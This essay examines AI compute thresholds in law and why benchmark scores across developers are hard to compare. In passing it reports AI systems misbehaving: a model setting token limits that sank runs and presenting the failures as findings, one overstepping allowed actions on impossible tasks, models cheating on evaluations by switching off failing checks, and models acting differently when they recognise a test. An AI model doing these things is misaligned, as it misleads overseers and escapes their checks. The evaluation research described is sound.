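OpenAI could spend less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5. Using their average value for k, which measures how much capability rises with compute, a developer that kept GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-5's score.

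Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on most of its measures when companies introduced reasoning models, but not on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because companies had not trained models for such conditions. The shift away from large training runs may be temporary, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5.

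A user can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. A model with a 5% chance of writing a working exploit on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95^50). Repeated attempts are useful for hacking because the attacker can run the code to see whether it works. They are much less useful for growing a pathogen, where each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory.

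Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that heavy computation at the time of use could let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise require 10^26. These figures are only illustrative. The extra computation costs money with every use, whereas a developer pays for training once. But the capacity for it is growing fast, with computing capacity for running AI agents up 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. None of the thresholds Ansari compares counts computation at the time of use. A law could hardly include it in a training threshold, because the developer doesn't know during training how much computation its customers will use on each task.

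### Distillation and other routes below the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos, as summarised by Ansari, identify four ways to build a very capable model while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, or use much more computation than usual when the model answers. In the first three cases, the developer benefits from earlier training that may not be included in its own compute total.

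Distillation has the same advantage, because someone else may have trained the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Distilling today's best models might reduce compute by less, but even a tenfold reduction would take a model from California's threshold down to the EU's.

Distillation needs a teacher model, so it mostly helps companies follow the leaders. If the leader has to report, officials will already know that an ability exists when a distilled copy appears, but they may not know who else has it or whether the copy has any safeguards. They may also have little time to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Independent research may explain some of that speed, but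 once the weights are public, attackers can use the ability regardless of its source.

### How many models are above each threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and listed 22 more that might have been. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A year later, CSIS counted only three above that level.

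Forecasters had expected far more. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) gave a median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario for 2027 and about 80 in its aggressive one.

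Much of the gap is probably due to missing information. Epoch AI had no numerical estimate for eight of its 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It can't fill in the missing estimates from benchmark scores, because most leading models are now reasoning models. If the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations to train, as the rough estimate mentioned earlier suggests, several of their competitors have probably passed 10^26 too. The count of three is therefore better treated as a minimum.

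Some of the gap may be real. Epoch AI assumed in its median projection that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to training models for public release. If companies have used a larger share than that assumption allows for experiments, unreleased models or serving customers, fewer public models will have crossed the threshold.

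The number of models also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI's forecast counts a model and its post-trained versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single model, while a law might require a report on each. California can't find the number by counting the transparency reports it requires, because they don't include compute and companies publish similar documents for smaller models. The confidential notices suggested earlier would let the state count the models itself.

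### Which way the threshold should move

A legislator who fears a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, has reason to lower the threshold every year. If that ability first appeared at 10^26 operations and the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to be 10^24 two years later to cover every developer that could train a model with that ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) draws this conclusion and adds that compute-based rules would eventually become unworkable, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

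A legislator who mainly wants early warning of *new* abilities has reason to raise the compute threshold. These abilities are most likely to appear in the largest models, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the largest ones. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030, though its scenarios range from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts that only 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. An agency could plausibly read that many reports with care. Raising the threshold would also meet David Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10^25.

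Evidence that older models are safe would strengthen the case for raising the threshold, and a little exists. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 had safeguards that a stolen or open model would lack, and a poll of individuals could easily miss an attack on a hospital or a power company. The laws also address rare disasters, and three months is too short a time to learn much about how likely those are.

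The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which fits poorly with the bill's criteria. The U.S. House of Representatives text calls for the threshold that best covers models posing catastrophic risk and excludes others. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, meeting those criteria would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set. It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

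One defence of this rule is that it assures small companies that no official will suddenly bring them under the law. The bill already addresses that worry by delaying any change until at least 180 days after publication. Allowing changes in both directions with the same notice would give small companies time to prepare and let the agency respond to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

### Effective compute

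Researchers have a measure that includes both compute and efficiency:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over a reference method

If a developer's methods are ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, a model trained with 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26. A fixed threshold of effective compute would automatically account for improvements in methods. None of the US and EU laws and bills compared here uses such a threshold, although the FRONTIER Act's instruction to consider efficiency comes close.

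The efficiency gain is hard to measure in practice. A proper measurement would require training a series of models with the old methods and estimating how much compute those methods would need to match the new model. Using a published average would be easier but extremely inexact. At the ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval, two years of progress could mean a gain of 4-fold or 2,500-fold. The effective compute of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could then be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^28. A company could not plan around such an uncertain estimate, and a court would have trouble upholding a fine based on it.

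There may be no single correct figure for how efficient a training method is. The Transformer's advantage over the older design was four times as large at 3 × 10^16 operations as at 10^15, so the figure depends on the size of the training run used for the comparison. Distillation complicates the measurement further, because a distilled model looks extraordinarily efficient even though its developer couldn't use distillation to surpass the best existing teacher model. A company would also have to reveal its training methods to show how efficient they were, and those are among its most valuable secrets.

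### What would show that compute has failed

A copy of a known model made with little compute would not show that compute is useless as a first filter, since officials could have learned of the danger from the original. It would be much worse if a model well below the threshold reached a dangerous ability before any model above it, because officials would have had no warning from developers' reports.

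Nobody outside the companies can check whether compute has already stopped tracking capability, because the compute figures for most leading models are secret. A regulator could check by collecting those figures in confidence and comparing them each year with results on the same national-security tests. It would also have to test some models below the reporting threshold, or it would not find capable models that the law had missed. If, say, three of the year's ten most capable models at hacking had taken fewer than 10^25 operations to train, and at least one of those three had been the first to reach its level of capability, compute would no longer be a sound way to decide who must report.

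## Why benchmark scores from different developers are hard to compare

If compute doesn't reliably predict what a model can do, officials will have to rely more on test results. But when one developer reports 76% on a test and another reports 70%, the gap may come from the models or from how each company ran the test.

Two companies could run SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, on the same model and report scores more than ten points apart. The benchmark has 500 tasks, which come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. Tests that the model can't see then check the fix, which counts only if it passes all of them.

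The table shows how much a score can change when testers alter one part of the set-up. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Besides SWE-bench, they cover GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions; Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks done on a computer's command line; and tau-bench, which tests them on customer service with a simulated customer.

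| What changed | Test | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness setting | GPQA Diamond | Between 74% and 80%, within the range of chance | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold, with GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold, with Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| Interface for sending requests to the model | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3 points | OpenAI's figure, cited by Epoch AI |
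| Interface for sending requests to the model | tau-bench | 23 points | MiniMax's figure, cited by Epoch AI |
| Five times as much memory | SWE-bench | 1.5 points | Anthropic |
| Computing resources, from strict limits to none | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |

### How one model gets two scores

Two developers that report scores on the same benchmark may not have run the same tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified on its o3 and o4-mini models, because it had trouble with the computing environment. A model that solved 358 of those 477 would score 75%. On the full set, it would score 71.6% if it failed all the missing tasks and 76.2% if it solved them all. Testers also revise benchmarks without changing their names. When Epoch AI re-ran SWE-bench Verified, it dropped tasks that gave different results each time, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI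 Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Each company writes its own prompt and chooses a "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. These choices can vary even within a company. OpenAI has published two software packages for running GPQA Diamond, with different prompts and default temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Such differences have little effect on current reasoning models' scores on simple question sets, but they matter more on tests where the model has to carry out a long task.

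On those long tests, the scaffold usually matters most. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. One company's scaffold might let the model search a whole project and run its own checks, while another's might only let it open files one at a time. According to gu-log, GPT-5.1 scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's scaffold, whereas OpenAI reported 76.3%. The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold, though other conditions may have differed.

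A more extreme case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. The foundation that runs it scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. The lower score came from a run at maximum reasoning effort, so too little reasoning probably doesn't explain it. The software company MindStudio explains that the adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Using the adapter is arguably fair, since OpenAI's products may do the same for customers. But OpenAI's launch chart put the 99.9% beside older models' scores from less favourable conditions.

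The computer that runs the test can also affect the result. In Anthropic's experiment with Terminal-Bench, the strictest set-up shut a task down as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of system faults, compared with 0.5% when there were no limits. Extra memory also made some solutions possible. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. The amount of memory a company provides would therefore affect which approach does better.

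Scores for models that reason at length also depend on how many tokens testers let them produce, because a model that reaches the limit before it answers gets no marks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA Diamond properly, but some cloud services that host it allow fewer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. If the lost runs were no harder than the rest, a limit like that would cut a score of 70% to about 55%.

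The number of attempts can matter more than anything in the table. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the chance that it fails all ten of ten independent attempts is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of solving the task at least once. If every task were like this, the model would score about 20% at a company that allowed one attempt and 89% at a company that counted the best of ten.

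Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so a one-attempt score can't be converted into a ten-attempt score without more data. A model that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 20% whether it gets one attempt or ten.

Scoring a model on the best of ten attempts suits hacking tests, because an attacker can tell which attempt worked. A multiple-choice exam doesn't reveal which answer is correct, but a company can ask its model the same question several times and submit the most common answer. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 78% of the time.

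Both companies would normally grade SWE-bench Verified with the same hidden tests. Many other benchmarks use a second AI model to grade the answers or, as in tau-bench, to play the customer. Epoch AI finds that the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect on scores, though it doesn't give a figure.

Finally, the model in the test may not be the one that customers use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of whether a model facing an impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't specify for that comparison whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If it had them, they could account for some of the improvement. In another comparison, OpenAI ran Astra and its rivals with the same generic software and left out protections that its own users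 normally get. This was fairer to the rivals, but it didn't test Astra as customers normally use it.

For open models, the version being tested also depends on who hosts it. One route to gpt-oss through a hosting service did not pass on the setting for how much the model reasons, so the model performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high".

Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability, which includes most of the choices above. If a developer spends weeks adapting tools and prompts to its own model but runs a rival's model on default settings, the difference in scores partly reflects that extra effort. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but thinks testers need the leading commercial tools to find out what the best models can do. Officials often want both a fair comparison and a measure of what the best models can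 do, and one score can't provide both.

Better elicitation can also look like a better model. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, covers three newer models and reports a best score of 15.8%. The Center also used stronger scaffolds for the new models, so nobody can tell from these two scores how much of the gain came from the models.

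### How large a gap has to be

Luck would separate the companies' scores even if they ran their tests identically. The questions on a benchmark are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a model may happen to be good at that sample. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 200 questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 points. When two such scores are compared, chance affects both, so the margin for the difference is √2 times as large, or about 9 points. Scores of 70% and 76% on a test of this size are therefore too close to show which model is better. For the same reason, Epoch AI could not attribute the range from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond to the prompt.

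Larger tests make smaller differences between scores detectable, but the number of questions needed rises quickly. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two scores near 75% would have to differ by more than 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Detecting a 3-point difference between scores near 70% would take about 1,800 questions.

An official can detect smaller differences between two models by comparing their answers question by question than by comparing their overall scores. Suppose one model gets 140 of 200 questions right and the other gets 150, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the second model solved 14 questions that the first missed, and the first solved four that the second missed, a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 3% of the time. If those counts were 40 and 30 instead, it would happen more than 20% of the time. The overall percentages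 are the same in both cases, so an official can't make this comparison if a company reports only its percentage.

Testers usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. This evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions the benchmark includes or any differences between the companies' set-ups. Anthropic recommends scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points on tests of this kind until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. That threshold is probably too low for comparisons between companies, because it reflects differences in computing resources but not in scaffolds.

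### Memorised answers and worn-out tests

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create, and recommended that other developers do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one reason. Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The tasks come from public software projects, which many developers use to train their models.

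OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. The models were OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini gave the details of one fix, including the line numbers changed, when given little more than the task's identification code.

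The other reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation". The bug report never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another task, the bug report described one problem, but the tests also checked for two others.

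Contamination raises scores more when tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that other models would have to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized which version of the software introduced an option that the tests required but the bug report did not. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best reported score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

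This doesn't show that memorization caused the rise, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds. But the 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair task and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. Near that score, a company could gain more from having trained on web pages that contain the tasks or their solutions than from improving its model's programming ability. Because each company trains on different data and keeps most of the details secret, outsiders can't correct the scores for this advantage.

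OpenAI now prefers SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. After a switch like this, officials can't compare a score on the new test with last year's score on the old one.

Tests also become less useful for comparing models when the models get too good at them. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Anson Ho says that most benchmarks now last only months before the best models solve nearly everything in them. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. If two companies both reported 100% on ExploitBench, one of their models could still be much better than the other at exploiting such flaws.

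Scores become less informative well before they reach 100%. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model to estimate Epoch AI's general capability index from a FrontierMath score. A score of 50% implies an index of about 162, with an uncertainty of less than one point, while a score of 95% implies an index of 176, with an uncertainty of four points. The post warns against trusting the exact curves, but the general pattern is sound. When a model gets nearly everything right, its score depends on a few hard or badly written questions.

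### Whether the test measures the right ability

Even if two companies run a fresh test in the same way and get precise scores, the scores could mislead an official if the test isn't what researchers call valid, meaning that it measures the ability people use it to judge. A programming test with short, well-defined tasks might be a valid test of fixing bugs but a poor test of running a software project.

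*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. An earlier round, published in October, included tasks in designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

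Hong, Burnham and Bye, who ran the October round, suggest several reasons why models' benchmark scores don't match their performance on real work. Benchmark makers tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on benchmarks. Real work also requires people to gather background information and judge what matters. The models did better at data analysis and programming than at open-ended tasks. When Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, it still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

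Tests of real work have limits too. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a 55-point change on a single task moves the average by five points. A model's rank also depends on which kinds of work a test covers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

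A single index can hide differences in what models do well. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index and set a record of 170 on the mathematics part, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. An official worried about attacks on software would learn little from a total score that rose because a model got better at mathematics.

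The gap between test results and real-world ability may be even larger for dangerous abilities. The virology questions and the laboratory trial described earlier gave opposite impressions of models from about the same time. If one company reported the first kind of test and another reported the second, one model would look alarming and the other harmless, even if the models were identical.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that seems careful in an obviously artificial exercise might be less careful with a real customer, and a model might do worse on a dangerous task because it has inferred that it is being tested. A company whose exercises look less realistic than another's could therefore get the more reassuring result.

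### Why national-security tests are harder still

Outsiders can at least re-run a public benchmark. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond and compared its results with the scores developers reported for their leading models. None of the differences was statistically significant. Developers could have raised their scores by generating many answers to each question and submitting the most common one, but if they did, the effect was too small for Epoch AI to detect. Officials can therefore largely trust developers' figures on a simple, public set of questions.

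Outsiders have much less reason to trust scores from national-security tests than scores from public benchmarks, because they can't repeat most of the tests. Companies often build these tests themselves and keep them private, which protects the tests but also hides their faults. Even in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, finding the faulty ones took repeated reviews by teams of engineers. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It approved one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to decide on the other four.

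Outside researchers also can't reproduce the most important test condition, because only the developer and the people it invites can test the model without its safeguards.

Companies also give different tests the same name. Suppose one company asks its model 200 written questions about pathogens, and it answers 60% correctly. Another gives volunteers two days to plan an experiment with the model's help, and an expert gives the plans an average score of 60%. Both companies could report "60% on our biological weapons evaluation". The first figure depends on what the model knows, while the second also depends on the volunteers' education and the expert's standards, so adjusting for prompts or tokens would not make them comparable.

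*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the test's conclusions apply more widely. Outside testers don't fully solve this problem, because developers can influence when the testers work, what they cover and what they publish.

These tests also tend to be small, since a realistic attack or a trial with volunteers costs far more than a multiple-choice question. The 9-point margin for two tests of 200 questions would grow to about 40 points if each test had only ten attempts. A company could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without clearly changing its reported score.

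### High scores for customers, low scores for regulators

A company has an incentive to report high programming scores when it is selling a model for that use, and low hacking scores when a regulator might restrict the same model for being too good at hacking. The two abilities overlap heavily, because finding a flaw in a program requires much of the skill needed to write it.

A company could report a high score to customers and a low one to the regulator without lying. If its model solves each task 20% of the time, it could tell customers that the model solves 89% of tasks within ten attempts and tell the regulator that it solves 20%. It could also give the model its best tools for the results it shows customers and basic tools for those it gives the regulator. When trying to win customers, it will keep adjusting the scaffold until the score stops rising, but when testing for danger, it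 could stop after the first scaffold doesn't work and truthfully report that the model failed.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe this problem in mathematics, where developers have announced solutions to several famous problems without disclosing how many others their models attempted, or at what cost. To get a proper success rate, they gave five models the same 68 unsolved problems with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. The rate might well be higher with a larger budget, but readers can at least see what was tried. A company could be similarly selective in a safety report by running eight tests for dangerous abilities and describing only the five with reassuring results.

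*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and finds recurring problems such as misaligned incentives and gamed results. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", because that has worked badly in other industries.

There is also evidence on the other side. Developers' GPQA scores held up when Epoch AI checked them. OpenAI stopped using a benchmark on which its models were doing well and published evidence that its own model had memorised parts of it. Anthropic measured a source of error that makes its own small leads less convincing. Companies don't always play down dangerous abilities either. OpenAI advertised its perfect score on ExploitBench when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

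The current rules may explain that last example better than candour does. Under current US law, a high score on ExploitBench doesn't by itself give OpenAI any new duty, so OpenAI could treat the result as good publicity. In June 2026, by contrast, the government's worries about hacking led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers. If a law imposed limits like that on every model above a certain score, a company just below the threshold could lose months of sales if more thorough testing raised its model's score. Officials would then have the most reason to doubt low scores when using them to decide which models to restrict.

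## How benchmark results could be made comparable

The least demanding remedy is to let developers keep their own tests but require them to describe the results in the same way. More demanding remedies change how developers test or have someone else do the testing.

### Reporting standards

The most detailed reporting standard covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for a good report, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's ability, the results, how people performed on the same test, and what the developer concluded. Most have a minimum level and a level for full credit. If an AI model graded the answers, for example, the report must name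 that model to meet the minimum and also describe any changes to it for full credit. A developer can give sensitive details to an independent body instead of publishing them, and include a statement from that body in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report met the standard at least partly, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. On the virology test described earlier, Google gave uncertainty ranges but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no uncertainty ranges. No report fully described how the company had drawn out its model's abilities, which is the information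 an outsider most needs to compare two scores.

Scores on the same virology test depended heavily on the answer format. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. If both models took all 322 questions, the margin of error for that 9-point difference is about 7.5 points, so o3 probably was better and the easier format had hidden it. A reader who knew the format OpenAI used could have suspected this, but could not have calculated o3's 44% from its 59%.

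No reporting standard can remove the differences between two set-ups; it can only tell readers what they were. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM rates the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well.

The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, has drafted voluntary guidance for a wider range of subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST had not announced a final version by early December.

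In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy. An erratic model is less useful to a business than a steady one with the same average score, but it may be more useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

Neither STREAM's criteria nor AI 800-2 covers trials that measure how much a model helps people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft on such trials for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the US government now uses.)

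### Fixed settings and best effort

A common protocol goes further and fixes the set-up itself. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, offers a useful rule for deciding what to fix. It advises testers to grade every model's answers in the same way, whatever the purpose of the test, but to choose the settings for producing those answers according to that purpose. Those comparing prompts should hold the settings constant, while those who want to know what a model can do should find the settings that suit it.

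Officials usually want to know both how models compare and what each can do, so a protocol could require two scores, one with fixed settings and one with the developer's best effort. Suppose one model scores 55% with fixed settings and 62% with best effort, while another scores 50% and 75%. The first does better with ordinary tools, but the second may be more dangerous if a skilled attacker uses it. A developer could make either model look better by reporting only one of the two scores.

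The fixed score removes differences in prompts, tools, token limits and grading. It can still be unfair, because the chosen tools may suit one model better than another. The best-effort score avoids that problem but depends on how hard each company tried. A protocol could limit differences in effort by setting a minimum and requiring a record of every configuration the company tried.

Tuning to the test can also inflate best-effort scores. If a company adjusts its prompts until the score on a set of questions stops rising, some of the gain will apply only to those questions. The International Network recommends tuning on one part of a benchmark, typically 70–80% of it, and reporting a score only on the rest.

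Using some of a test's questions for tuning makes the final score less precise. On a 322-question test, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the company keeps only a quarter of the questions for the final score, the margin doubles to about 10 points. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a company with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share. For small tests of dangerous skills, a separate set of practice questions would be better than dividing the few test questions that exist.

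### A shared reference model

Developers could keep their own test set-ups if each also tested the same older model. Suppose company A reports 76% for its new model and company B reports 70%, while the older model scores 60% in A's set-up and 48% in B's. A's new model is 16 points ahead of the older model and B's is 22 points ahead, so A's apparent lead probably came from its set-up.

The adjustment works only if a set-up helps every model about equally, and there is evidence that it doesn't always. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests by national AI institutes, found that more random word choice made one model worse at hacking tasks but had little effect on another. Removing a tool for typing commands also hurt the first model more. If a company built its software around its own new model, the reference model would probably score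 poorly with that software, which would exaggerate the new model's lead. Using three or four reference models from different developers would make such exaggeration easier to spot.

The reference should be an open model, so that nobody can change or withdraw it, and everyone would have to host it in the same way. An extra run of an old model costs little compared with developing a new test, so this would be a good addition to any reporting rule.

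### Private and rotating questions

None of the remedies so far prevents a model from being trained on the test questions. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that uses data developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that interpret images as well as text.

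Private questions greatly reduce the problem of memorised answers, but test set-ups can still differ unless the owner of the questions also runs the test. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may also be able to read the questions in its logs. A contract can forbid this, and the tester can replace some of the questions each year in case the developer breaks it.

### One evaluator for every model

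An organisation that tests every model can use the same questions, graders and budget for each. Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Epoch AI publishes results on more than 40 benchmarks, and the company Artificial Analysis also compares models from many developers. Private groups like these mostly test the versions that customers can use, with safeguards on.

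Government institutes can sometimes provide better comparisons. CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, and it worked with UK AISI to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out after the company launched the model on 16 July but before the planned release of its weights on 27 July. According to UK AISI, the institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. Officials therefore had a comparison from a single source before anyone could download the model.

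A common evaluator can still make mistakes, and these would affect every score it produced. Its tools may also suit some models better than others. Models sometimes get high scores without doing the task, for example by searching for the answers online or switching off a check that their program fails. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in its tests of frontier models. If an evaluator catches one model cheating but misses another, their scores won't be comparable even under identical settings, so the evaluator also has to read the records of the runs.

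### What joint exercises found

American and British officials both tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, using what NIST called "separate but complementary tests". The different tests gave them a broader view of the model, but neither team could check the other's scores.

The international network has tried to develop common methods, beginning in November 2024 with a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), described the pilot as a proof of concept. Seah and colleagues reported in January 2026 on its third exercise, which covered AI agents. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

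The cyber teams tested two unnamed models on capture-the-flag tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, varying one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks and 11% of the Cybench tasks. Adding a worked example to the prompt lowered Model F's Intercode score from 57% to 51%, the largest effect of any prompt they compared in detail. An official would therefore learn almost nothing from a company's report that "our model solves 68% of capture-the-flag tasks" unless the company also named the benchmark.

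Other results suggest that testers could save money by limiting token budgets and repeat attempts. Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped. Running each task up to five times reduced the uncertainty, but running it ten times reduced it little further.

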